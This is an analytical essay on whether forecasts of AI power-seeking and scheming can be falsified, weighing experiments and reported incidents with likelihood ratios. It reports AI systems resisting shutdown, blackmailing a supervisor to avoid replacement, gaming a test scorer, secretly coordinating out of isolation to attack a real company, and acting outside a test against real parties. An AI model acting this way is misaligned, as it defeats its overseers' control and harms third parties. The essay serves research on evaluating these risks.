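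The most important figure is the 0.05 probability that a model that isn't a schemer would try to escape. Such a model might do so because it is imitating a rebellious computer from fiction. Guive cites 2023 work by Roger Grosse and others, who traced a language model's response to a similar threat back to the training texts that had most influenced it. One was a dialogue with HAL from a sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If researchers could use this method to rule out imitation and reduce 0.05 to 0.01, the ratio would rise from 11 to 55, and an escape attempt would raise confidence that the model is a schemer to 86 percent. Making the threat more convincing would help less, because the 0.55 probability that a schemer tries to escape can rise to at most 1.

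### Ten tests that count as one

The figure of 12 for ten weak observations assumes that they are independent, meaning that once we know which view is true, learning one result doesn't help us predict the next. Tests on related models seldom meet this condition, because developers train many models on much the same public text and often build one model from another. Suppose that ten models learned from the same science fiction, so that either all of them resist shutdown in a test or none does. If they all resist, the ratio is 1.3, the same as for a single model. If the ten come from three developers whose methods are unrelated, and models from the same developer always behave the same way, the ratio is 1.3 cubed, or about 2.

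A hundred runs of the same blackmail scenario don't count as a hundred separate tests of a power-seeking forecast. Likewise, ten obedient models from one company don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence against it.

One forum writer used a likelihood ratio to compare two forecasts. In the writer's reading, Carlsmith's report on scheming gave a 25 percent chance to a finding like one that researchers reported in 2025, while people with views close to MIRI's would have given it more than 75 percent, a ratio of at least 3 in their favour. But the writer noted that this second group had probably not written down predictions of when scheming would appear. If they had spread their confidence over the possible thresholds, they might have given any one of them far less than 75 percent.

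### When friendly behaviour tells us something

Like the coworker's cookies, friendly behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1 if both views expect it equally, so even a million polite conversations would favour neither view. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Guive quotes, Bostrom writes that an unfriendly AI in a controlled environment would behave well so that people let it out.

The ratio is exactly 1 only if the unfriendly AI never slips. Suppose that in each conversation it has a one in a thousand chance of revealing itself, and that a friendly AI never appears to. One polite conversation then has a ratio of 0.999. A thousand independent ones have

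$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37,$$

which takes someone from 50 percent confidence in hidden goals to 27 percent. This is the strength of the forum critic's point about mistakes. A defender who thinks that millions of conversations are uninformative has to say that the slip rate is practically zero, and explain why models that make so many other mistakes never make this one. The defender can still reply that conversations with one model aren't independent, or that almost none of them offers anything worth seizing.

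Guive notes that observing thoughts of taking over the world inside a model would support the scheming theory, so failing to find them must count somewhat against it. If current tools had a one in five chance of finding such thoughts in a schemer and never reported them falsely, finding nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for scheming over not scheming. With better tools, finding nothing would be stronger evidence against scheming.

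### How far a forecaster can expect to move

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes a limit on how much people can expect their own opinions to change. Today's confidence has to equal the probability-weighted average of the levels one might hold later. If someone at 1 percent thought she was more than 50 percent likely to reach 2 percent, that average would already be above 1 percent. In general, the chance that one's confidence will ever double is at most 50 percent, and the chance that it will ever grow tenfold is at most 10 percent.

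The same limit applies to people who are nearly sure of disaster. Someone who puts 90 percent on the forecast puts 10 percent on its being wrong, so she can put at most a 20 percent chance on ever falling to even odds. She can expect to remain confident, but some possible evidence should be able to change her mind. If she can't describe any that would bring her down to even odds, she should ask whether 90 percent is the right figure.

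A steady drift in one direction isn't always a mistake. Suppose someone thinks it 80 percent likely that the next model will be alarmingly clever, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. Her risk now is

$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.1=0.42.$$

The forecaster will probably become more worried, with her estimate rising to 50 percent, but there is a smaller chance that it will fall to 10 percent. A reader of the essay gave the opposite case, in which someone expects a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until 2050 and none afterwards. That person should grow a little calmer each year that nothing happens. If she doesn't, she has changed her forecast.

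### What a usable falsifier needs

To be falsifiable in practice, a power-seeking forecast needs to specify a date, a capability level, a class of goals, a control condition and a threshold. If any of these is missing, its defenders can explain away a failure without contradicting the forecast.

A forecast's date determines when it can be judged. The researcher who cited DeepSeek's R1 also published forecasts about how models reason. In one, the researcher gave a 70 percent chance that three named models from 2024 and 2025 will be able to follow the topic of at least 99 percent of the written reasoning of ordinary language models trained in 2025 and 2026, excluding models that people deliberately made harder to read. This forecast isn't about power, but anyone can see when it falls due and roughly what would refute it.

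Evaluators have to measure capability by some means other than power-seeking, such as success on a fixed set of tasks. Carlsmith thinks capabilities are comparatively easy to test, though a schemer might hide them by failing on purpose. A forecast can also name particular systems. Before either model existed, one sceptic wrote that he didn't expect GPT-5 or GPT-6 to develop a desire for resources or survival spontaneously, unless developers reinforced those impulses. This is a definite prediction from the rival view, but its exception has the same weakness as the forum defender's. If a model did develop a desire to survive, someone could argue that rewarding it for finishing long jobs had reinforced that impulse.

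Different goals lead to opposite predictions, so the forecast has to name a class of goals. In Guive's deletion test, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist may accept deletion if it expects the next model to make them, but an agent that wants to maximise its own reward can't gain anything that way. As in a forum discussion of shutdown experiments, it also helps to distinguish an agent that protects itself because someone told it to finish a task from one that training has made self-protective in general. Both resist shutdown halfway through a task, but only the second would be expected to resist when it has no task.

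A control condition is a matching set of trials that lacks the supposed cause. Without one, researchers can't tell whether an agent resists shutdown to protect its goal or tampers with everything it finds. The threshold is how often the behaviour must occur to count as evidence, since language models can produce almost any behaviour in a few runs out of ten thousand.

### An illustration

Take the forecast that sufficiently capable AI systems will resist being switched off. The following version, which is only an illustration and comes from no holder of the view, meets all five requirements:

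> By the end of 2028, independent evaluators will have tested the leading models from five developers with separate training methods. Each model can finish at least half of a fixed set of software tasks that take a skilled person a working week. Earlier choices between pay-offs have also shown that each model will give up something to finish a job when its operators have asked it to stop. During the test, the models work on long jobs and can easily disable a coming shutdown. The shutdown would interrupt the job in half of the trials and come after the model had handed in its work in the other half. Models from at least three developers will disable the shutdown in at least 20 percent of the trials where it would interrupt the job, and at least four times as often as in the other trials.

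Suppose someone who holds the forecast gives a predicted observation a probability of 0.8 and a sceptic gives it 0.2. If the observation occurs, the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of the forecast, and someone who began with 50 percent confidence in the forecast moves to 80 percent. If it doesn't occur, they move to 20 percent.

The holder might object that a model able to do a week's work is still too weak, and that a sensible agent would wait until it could survive on its own. She may be right, but she then has to lower her 0.8, which makes failure less damaging to her view but also makes success weaker support for it. At 0.4, the ratio for success falls to 2, and the ratio for failure is 0.6/0.8, or 3/4.

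A forecaster might also say that the models will recognise the test. One defender has compared a model in a staged scenario to an actor, whose part tells us nothing about his character. As a partial remedy, Carlsmith suggests training one model to tell real opportunities from simulated ones while another tries to produce simulations that fool it. Evaluators could then leave out any scenario that the models can recognise. If the forecaster still rejects the result on this ground, she also has to reject results from staged blackmail scenarios, including any she has counted in her favour.

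Another objection is that no model may qualify, because developers might succeed in making every model stop willingly when asked. The test would then give no evidence about agents that prefer to finish, but the result would still be evidence about the holder's forecast for real systems, which assumes that such agents will be common. She should therefore give a separate probability that at least five models will qualify.

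Finally, a holder of the strong version could point out that disabling a shutdown isn't the same as disempowering people. A failed test would not refute the claim that some later system will disempower people, but it would weaken the claim that capable agents seek power. The strong version needs that second claim as a premise, so her confidence in it would also have to fall.

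## What experiments and incidents since 2025 have tested

In 2023, researchers had almost no evidence about whether working AI systems seek power. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, surveyed the literature and interviewed six researchers who worked on the risk, none of them sceptics. She found the conceptual case for power-seeking strong, since Bostrom's argument is simple and several theorems support it, but the empirical case weak. Some agents had sought power in toy environments, but she knew of no convincing example in the real world. Perez and colleagues had reported in 2022 that language models would say they were willing to acquire resources and preserve their options. Hadshar pointed out that such a model may only be imitating its training text, and that saying it is willing to do something is not the same as doing it.

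She thought the evidence might be weak because power-seeking requires more capability, or more consistent pursuit of goals, than 2023 models had, but she didn't say at what level of either power-seeking should appear.

She had much better evidence of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. OpenAI had trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Researchers had collected more than 70 such cases by 2023. Specification gaming is therefore the default explanation when an AI system cheats on a test.

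### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

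The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When they added that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when they said the instruction took priority over all others.

All thirteen models could have allowed the shutdown, so the test could have gone against the forecast. Thorstad suggests that most of the results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 might be evidence against widespread resistance. That is fair for the runs with clear instructions, but without them o3 and GPT-5 resisted at least 88 percent of the time. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which no model could do serious harm.

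Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, asked whether the models were protecting themselves or were unsure what their users wanted. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they ran a version of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times for each wording. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was the request that would shut it down, so a run failed if the model first tried to save its answers.

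| What they told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (the shutdown message comes as a surprise) | 7 percent |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84 percent |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100 percent |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100 percent |
| Shut down once you have handed in your answers | 100 percent |

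OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. A model that failed about 0.3 percent of the time would complete a thousand runs without a failure only one time in twenty, so a failure rate above that is unlikely.

A model that valued survival for its own sake should sometimes have resisted under the conditions in the last two rows. None did, so the claim that these models value survival for its own sake made a testable prediction that failed on this task.

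Instrumental convergence instead predicts that a model will resist a shutdown that would stop it from finishing its task, and comply when it has nothing left to do. The table shows this pattern. But the pattern also fits a model that does what it thinks its user wants and can't tell which of two instructions matters more. In a third of the runs where Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. After a warning, there were fewer such runs, but the share that raised this possibility was 89 percent. One of the investigators compared this to an escape room, where a player told that picking up a key will end the game early may assume that the announcement is part of the game.

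Under the post, one of the investigators argued with readers about what counts as instrumental convergence. He distinguished a narrow kind, in which a model resists shutdown because it would stop the task the model has just received, from a general kind, in which training has made the model protect itself whatever its task. He thought the tests were evidence only of the narrow kind. A reader replied that the narrow kind is what people have always feared, and that an AI that concludes in every session that survival helps with its current task is about as dangerous as one that always wants to survive. The investigator answered that if people can set the goal in each session, they can also add a rule that accepting shutdown comes first.

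This disagreement is about how much danger follows from the result, and no row of the table settles it. A reader predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not remove the resistance. The investigator agreed, because a model in such a strange situation couldn't infer what the user intended. Since both sides expect the same outcome, testing that prediction wouldn't settle the disagreement either.

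Another reader proposed replacing the maths problems with a goal that developers had trained into the model. One of the investigators expected this to produce more resistance. The experiment would be worth running, because conflicting instructions couldn't explain resistance from a model that had received none.

One of Palisade's researchers later wrote that the team had never claimed to find a survival drive and had always thought the models resisted shutdown to finish their tasks. Both groups therefore regard the results as consistent with their own view.

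### Blackmail in a fictional office

Anthropic's best-known experiment is further from ordinary use. Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic later published a study of such scenarios under the name "agentic misalignment". Yudkowsky and Soares count the blackmail as evidence for their theory.

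Claude could have left the supervisor alone, so a contrary result was possible, but the designers made it less likely. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) note in *Lessons from a Chimp* that, by Anthropic's account, the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They conclude that the experiment shows models can behave this way, but tells us little about how often they would in a less contrived setting.

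One result from Anthropic's study is harder to attribute to confusing instructions. Some models turned to blackmail when they faced only the threat of replacement, without a goal that conflicted with the company's. Explicit safety instructions didn't completely stop the behaviour. These results suggest that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation, although Gemini accepted replacement every time in the maths test, where it had clear instructions about what to do. The two findings concern different models and very different situations, so finding out which difference matters would require changing one thing at a time.

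### A benchmark that went down

InstrumentalEval, a benchmark built by He and colleagues in 2025, tests whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It contains 76 tasks in six groups, including evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. The model answers in words, and another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it displays the behaviour. Answers that score 0.5 or more count as instrumental.

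Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, applied the benchmark to OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released saved copies from successive points in training. They reasoned that if the instrumental convergence argument applies to language models, such behaviour is likely to appear during reinforcement learning, because this is the first stage after pretraining that directly rewards a model for reaching an objective. In OLMo's training, the rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer was correct.

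The share of instrumental answers was 25 percent before the developers trained the model on preferences between answers, and 38 percent afterwards. It reached 46 percent early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 12 percent in the finished model. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 36 to 22 percent between the first and last of these stages. Of the 76 tasks, 16 changed category between the earliest copy and the finished model, 13 from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that 3 or fewer of the 16 would become instrumental is about 1 percent.

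The fall is better established than the rise before it. When Alparslan and colleagues asked a second AI model to judge the same answers, the two judges agreed on 88 percent of those from the finished model but on only 55 percent at the peak. Suppose the second judge also labelled about 46 percent of the answers at the peak as instrumental. Two judges who paid no attention to the answers would then agree on

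$$0.46^2+0.54^2\approx 0.50$$

of them, so 55 percent is hardly better than chance. The same calculation for the finished model gives 79 percent.

They also checked whether menacing language in some of the prompts explained the trend. They removed from the scores whatever allowed a simple classifier to recognise the menacing prompts, and the averages for all sixteen copies stayed the same to three decimal places. This suggests that the procedure couldn't have changed the averages, in which case it was a weak check.

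The benchmark could therefore produce evidence against the forecast, and it did, but only against the claim that reinforcement learning of any kind makes a model pursue instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone. They also grant that the finished model may only have become less likely to express instrumental reasoning. The benchmark measures what a model writes about imaginary situations, and some of its prompts are leading questions, such as whether the model would take steps that people might not immediately notice.

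A high score may therefore reflect obedience to the prompt. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) offers one way to check. It adds a short sentence to the prompt that either encourages uninterrupted work or forbids deception and resistance to shutdown, then measures the gap between the two sets of scores. If changing that one sentence shifts the score across most of its range, the score reflects the prompt more than the model's goals.

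### Lessons from the apes

The criticism of the blackmail scenario is part of a broader criticism of research into scheming. Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and researchers in the field took such cases as signs of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace once hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would interpret for wild apes. But one of Nim's "sentences" was sixteen signs long and consisted of repeated demands for an orange, and videos of his sessions showed Terrace that the trainers were prompting the right signs without noticing.

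Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research keeps making the same mistakes: it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated terms. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had been formally peer reviewed when they wrote.

Summerfield and colleagues' point about hypotheses matters most for falsifiability. Many studies report that models sometimes depart from perfect behaviour, but that is the wrong baseline because models also make random mistakes without any hidden aim. In one study of models playing chess against Stockfish, the researchers counted an unexpected move as a possible hack because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a plain bad move would have passed as evidence of hacking. Summerfield and colleagues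 do accept the study's finding that o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of its games.

They also suggest a possible control for the shutdown tests. An experimenter would tell a model to recommend dessert A, and then tell it that dessert B is better. If the model wavers between the desserts about as often as between finishing its sums and shutting down, the shutdown tests have measured how models handle contradictory instructions. A forecaster who thinks that models treat shutdown differently has to expect more resistance in the shutdown case, so this control could prove her wrong.

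They anticipate the objection that an anecdote is enough if the worry is about worst cases. They answer that a tennis player who calls a good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern can tell us which. This is right about whether models *will* scheme, though a single well-documented case does show that they *can*. To the objection that capabilities are growing too fast for researchers to run every possible control, they concede that researchers may sometimes have to publish early. They reject the idea that high stakes justify weaker evidence, because how bad a disaster would be doesn't affect how likely it is.

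Palisade's researcher also replied to critics of such experiments, and partly agreed with them. Anyone who tries enough prompts can elicit almost any behaviour, so readers need to know how hard the experimenters searched. Suppose that one scenario in ten would make a harmless model misbehave through some accident of wording. A designer who tries two scenarios has a chance of

$$1-0.9^2=0.19$$

of finding at least one that works. If she tries twenty, the chance is 88 percent. The researcher said that Palisade had found shutdown resistance at about the second attempt, which makes the result more impressive than readers could have known.

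The same problem affects experiments that make a behaviour disappear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda revised their instructions after seeing how Gemini failed to follow earlier ones. To check that the new wording wasn't tailored to Gemini, they tried it unchanged on o3 and o4-mini, where it worked just as well. Palisade's clearer instructions had worked less well, even in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's version of the test.

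### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to leave messages for one another. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. No experimenter had written a scenario for them to act out, and the company they attacked was real.

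OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices investigating, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had decided that their problems were impossible. According to Greenblatt, the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on any problem, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheats.

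The agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to search the records. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them. Wijk said the AI analysis was very credulous and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning.

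Agents that could contact one another and thought their problems impossible would have been evidence against the forecast if they had simply reported failure. About 500 of the 1,200 agents took no part in the attack, and at least one refused because it judged the attack malicious. A prediction that nearly all or almost none of the agents would join would have been wrong, but neither side had said beforehand what share it expected.

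The agents sometimes gave up their own success for the group's. One reasoned that it should obey the collective and, after some delay, ran an experiment that would make it fail its own task. This behavior would be evidence against a forecast that each agent will protect itself, but it could support a forecast that agents protect whatever serves their goal, if they shared that goal. Both forecasts are called instrumental convergence, so forecasters have to choose between them before the next incident.

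### Ten runs out of 122

Shivam (2026) reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, an agent acted outside the test, against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

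AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, and not told them to avoid deceiving people. It believes the agents may have been more inventive because the tasks were nearly impossible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes AISI as saying it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent thought everything it encountered was part of the exercise, the case resembles Gemini's escape room. AISI described its evidence on this as mixed.

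This incident is more informative than most because AISI reported how many runs there were. The other 112 runs contained no such action, and neither did any run with the other five models. All the runs had the same task and open internet access. The ten bad runs are a problem for the view that training reliably prevents such conduct. Someone who thinks capable agents generally behave this way has to explain why the other five models never did. They could reply that Mythos 5 was the most capable, which would be convincing if they had ranked the models by some other test beforehand.

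### Whether anyone predicted the incidents

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz called the attack "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. Cotra, who had worried about such risks for years and helped investigate the attack, titled her account on Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both can be right if people had predicted the general pattern, as economists do in Hayek's account, but not its scale or date. Compared with the incidents of six months earlier, Cotra thought the attack was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover.

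By July 2026 the general pattern was no longer a risky prediction. In May, METR had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for instance by escaping from test environments or faking results. Anyone who had read it would have expected more such incidents. The coordination among hundreds of agents was new, however, and OpenAI called it the first known case of an automated group acting offensively without authorisation. AISI also said its testers had not anticipated the extent and severity of what they saw.

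The clearest earlier forecast among these sources came from the reader of the shutdown tests who defended the broad view of instrumental convergence. He expected instrumental reasoning to grow stronger as developers trained models on longer tasks. His forecast gives a direction but no measure or date. The incidents fit it better than they fit the view that better training would have solved the problem by now. The fall in OLMo-3's scores doesn't contradict it, because OLMo-3's training rewarded answering questions rather than carrying out long projects.

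### Convergence or cheating on a test

The agents in both incidents acquired things Bostrom would recognise as resources, such as access to other computers and information about their circumstances, as means to other ends. This is good evidence that an agent with a narrow goal may seek such means without being asked.

The ExploitGym incident is limited evidence of convergence, which is a claim about many different final goals. The agents all had the same kind of task and needed the same scorer to accept their answers, so 1,200 of them are much closer to one case than to 1,200. AISI's evaluation adds a second case, but its agents were also told to break into computers. An agent trained and instructed to hack may hack too widely without any general tendency to seek power. Researchers would learn more from agents with unrelated jobs, such as bookkeeping and translation. If those agents sought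 the same kinds of access as the hacking agents, specification gaming on a hacking test couldn't explain it.

Specification gaming explains the attack on the scorer quite well, as it explained the boat that drove in circles. It explains the division of labour, the requests and assignments, and the days of research less well. These look like planning towards a distant result, which the argument for power-seeking needs and which Hadshar thought the models of 2023 might lack. The finding is still far from establishing the strong version, since the agents seem to have been pursuing a better score, and no one has shown that they sought control over people for any longer-term purpose.

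The incidents weaken one of Thorstad's objections. He wrote in June 2026 that the best study of shutdown resistance involved no significant harm. A month later, agents had broken into a real company, though not to avoid a shutdown.

### Which incidents become public

Reporting incidents like this is voluntary in the United States, so companies can choose not to disclose them. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for about two months before anyone realised. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. That statement covers only what they saw in six days, not what lay outside the agreed scope.

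A lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence against the forecasts. In June 2026 someone could have pointed to the lack of any known attack by a group of agents, although the agents were already leaving one another notes. If companies tend to hide embarrassing cases, the public record makes AI systems look safer than they are.

Selective reporting also distorts the evidence in the other direction, because nobody publishes an account of agents that did their work and stopped. Suppose that one person thinks agents misbehave in 10 percent of runs and another thinks 1 percent. Over 1,000 runs, the second person still expects at least one incident with probability

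$$1-0.99^{1000}>0.9999.$$

Both of them expect some incidents, so news of a single one gives neither a reason to change their mind, but the number of incidents per thousand runs would, because one expects about 100 and the other about 10. AISI's result of 10 out of 122 is therefore more useful evidence than a longer, more alarming story without a total.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, such a review should establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether particular training led to the conduct. Logs that also covered ordinary runs would let both sides of the debate count the cases in which an agent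 had an opportunity to seek power and did not take it.

| Study or incident | Was a contrary result possible? | How far does it separate the views? |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Yes, all thirteen models could have shut down | Little, since a wish to finish and confusion about instructions both predict resistance |
| Google DeepMind's follow-up | Yes, models could have resisted clear instructions | Well against a survival drive, hardly at all between narrow convergence and instruction-following |
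| Anthropic's blackmail scenarios | Yes, but the designers had closed off other routes | Little, without knowing how many scenarios they tried |
| InstrumentalEval on OLMo-3 | Yes, and the score ended below its starting point | Somewhat, against the claim that any reinforcement learning strengthens instrumental goals |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Only in principle, since nobody had said what share of agents would join | Somewhat against the view that trained models stay within bounds, little between convergence and cheating |
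| AISI's 122 runs | Yes, and 112 runs contained no unsanctioned action | Somewhat, against confident forecasts on either side |
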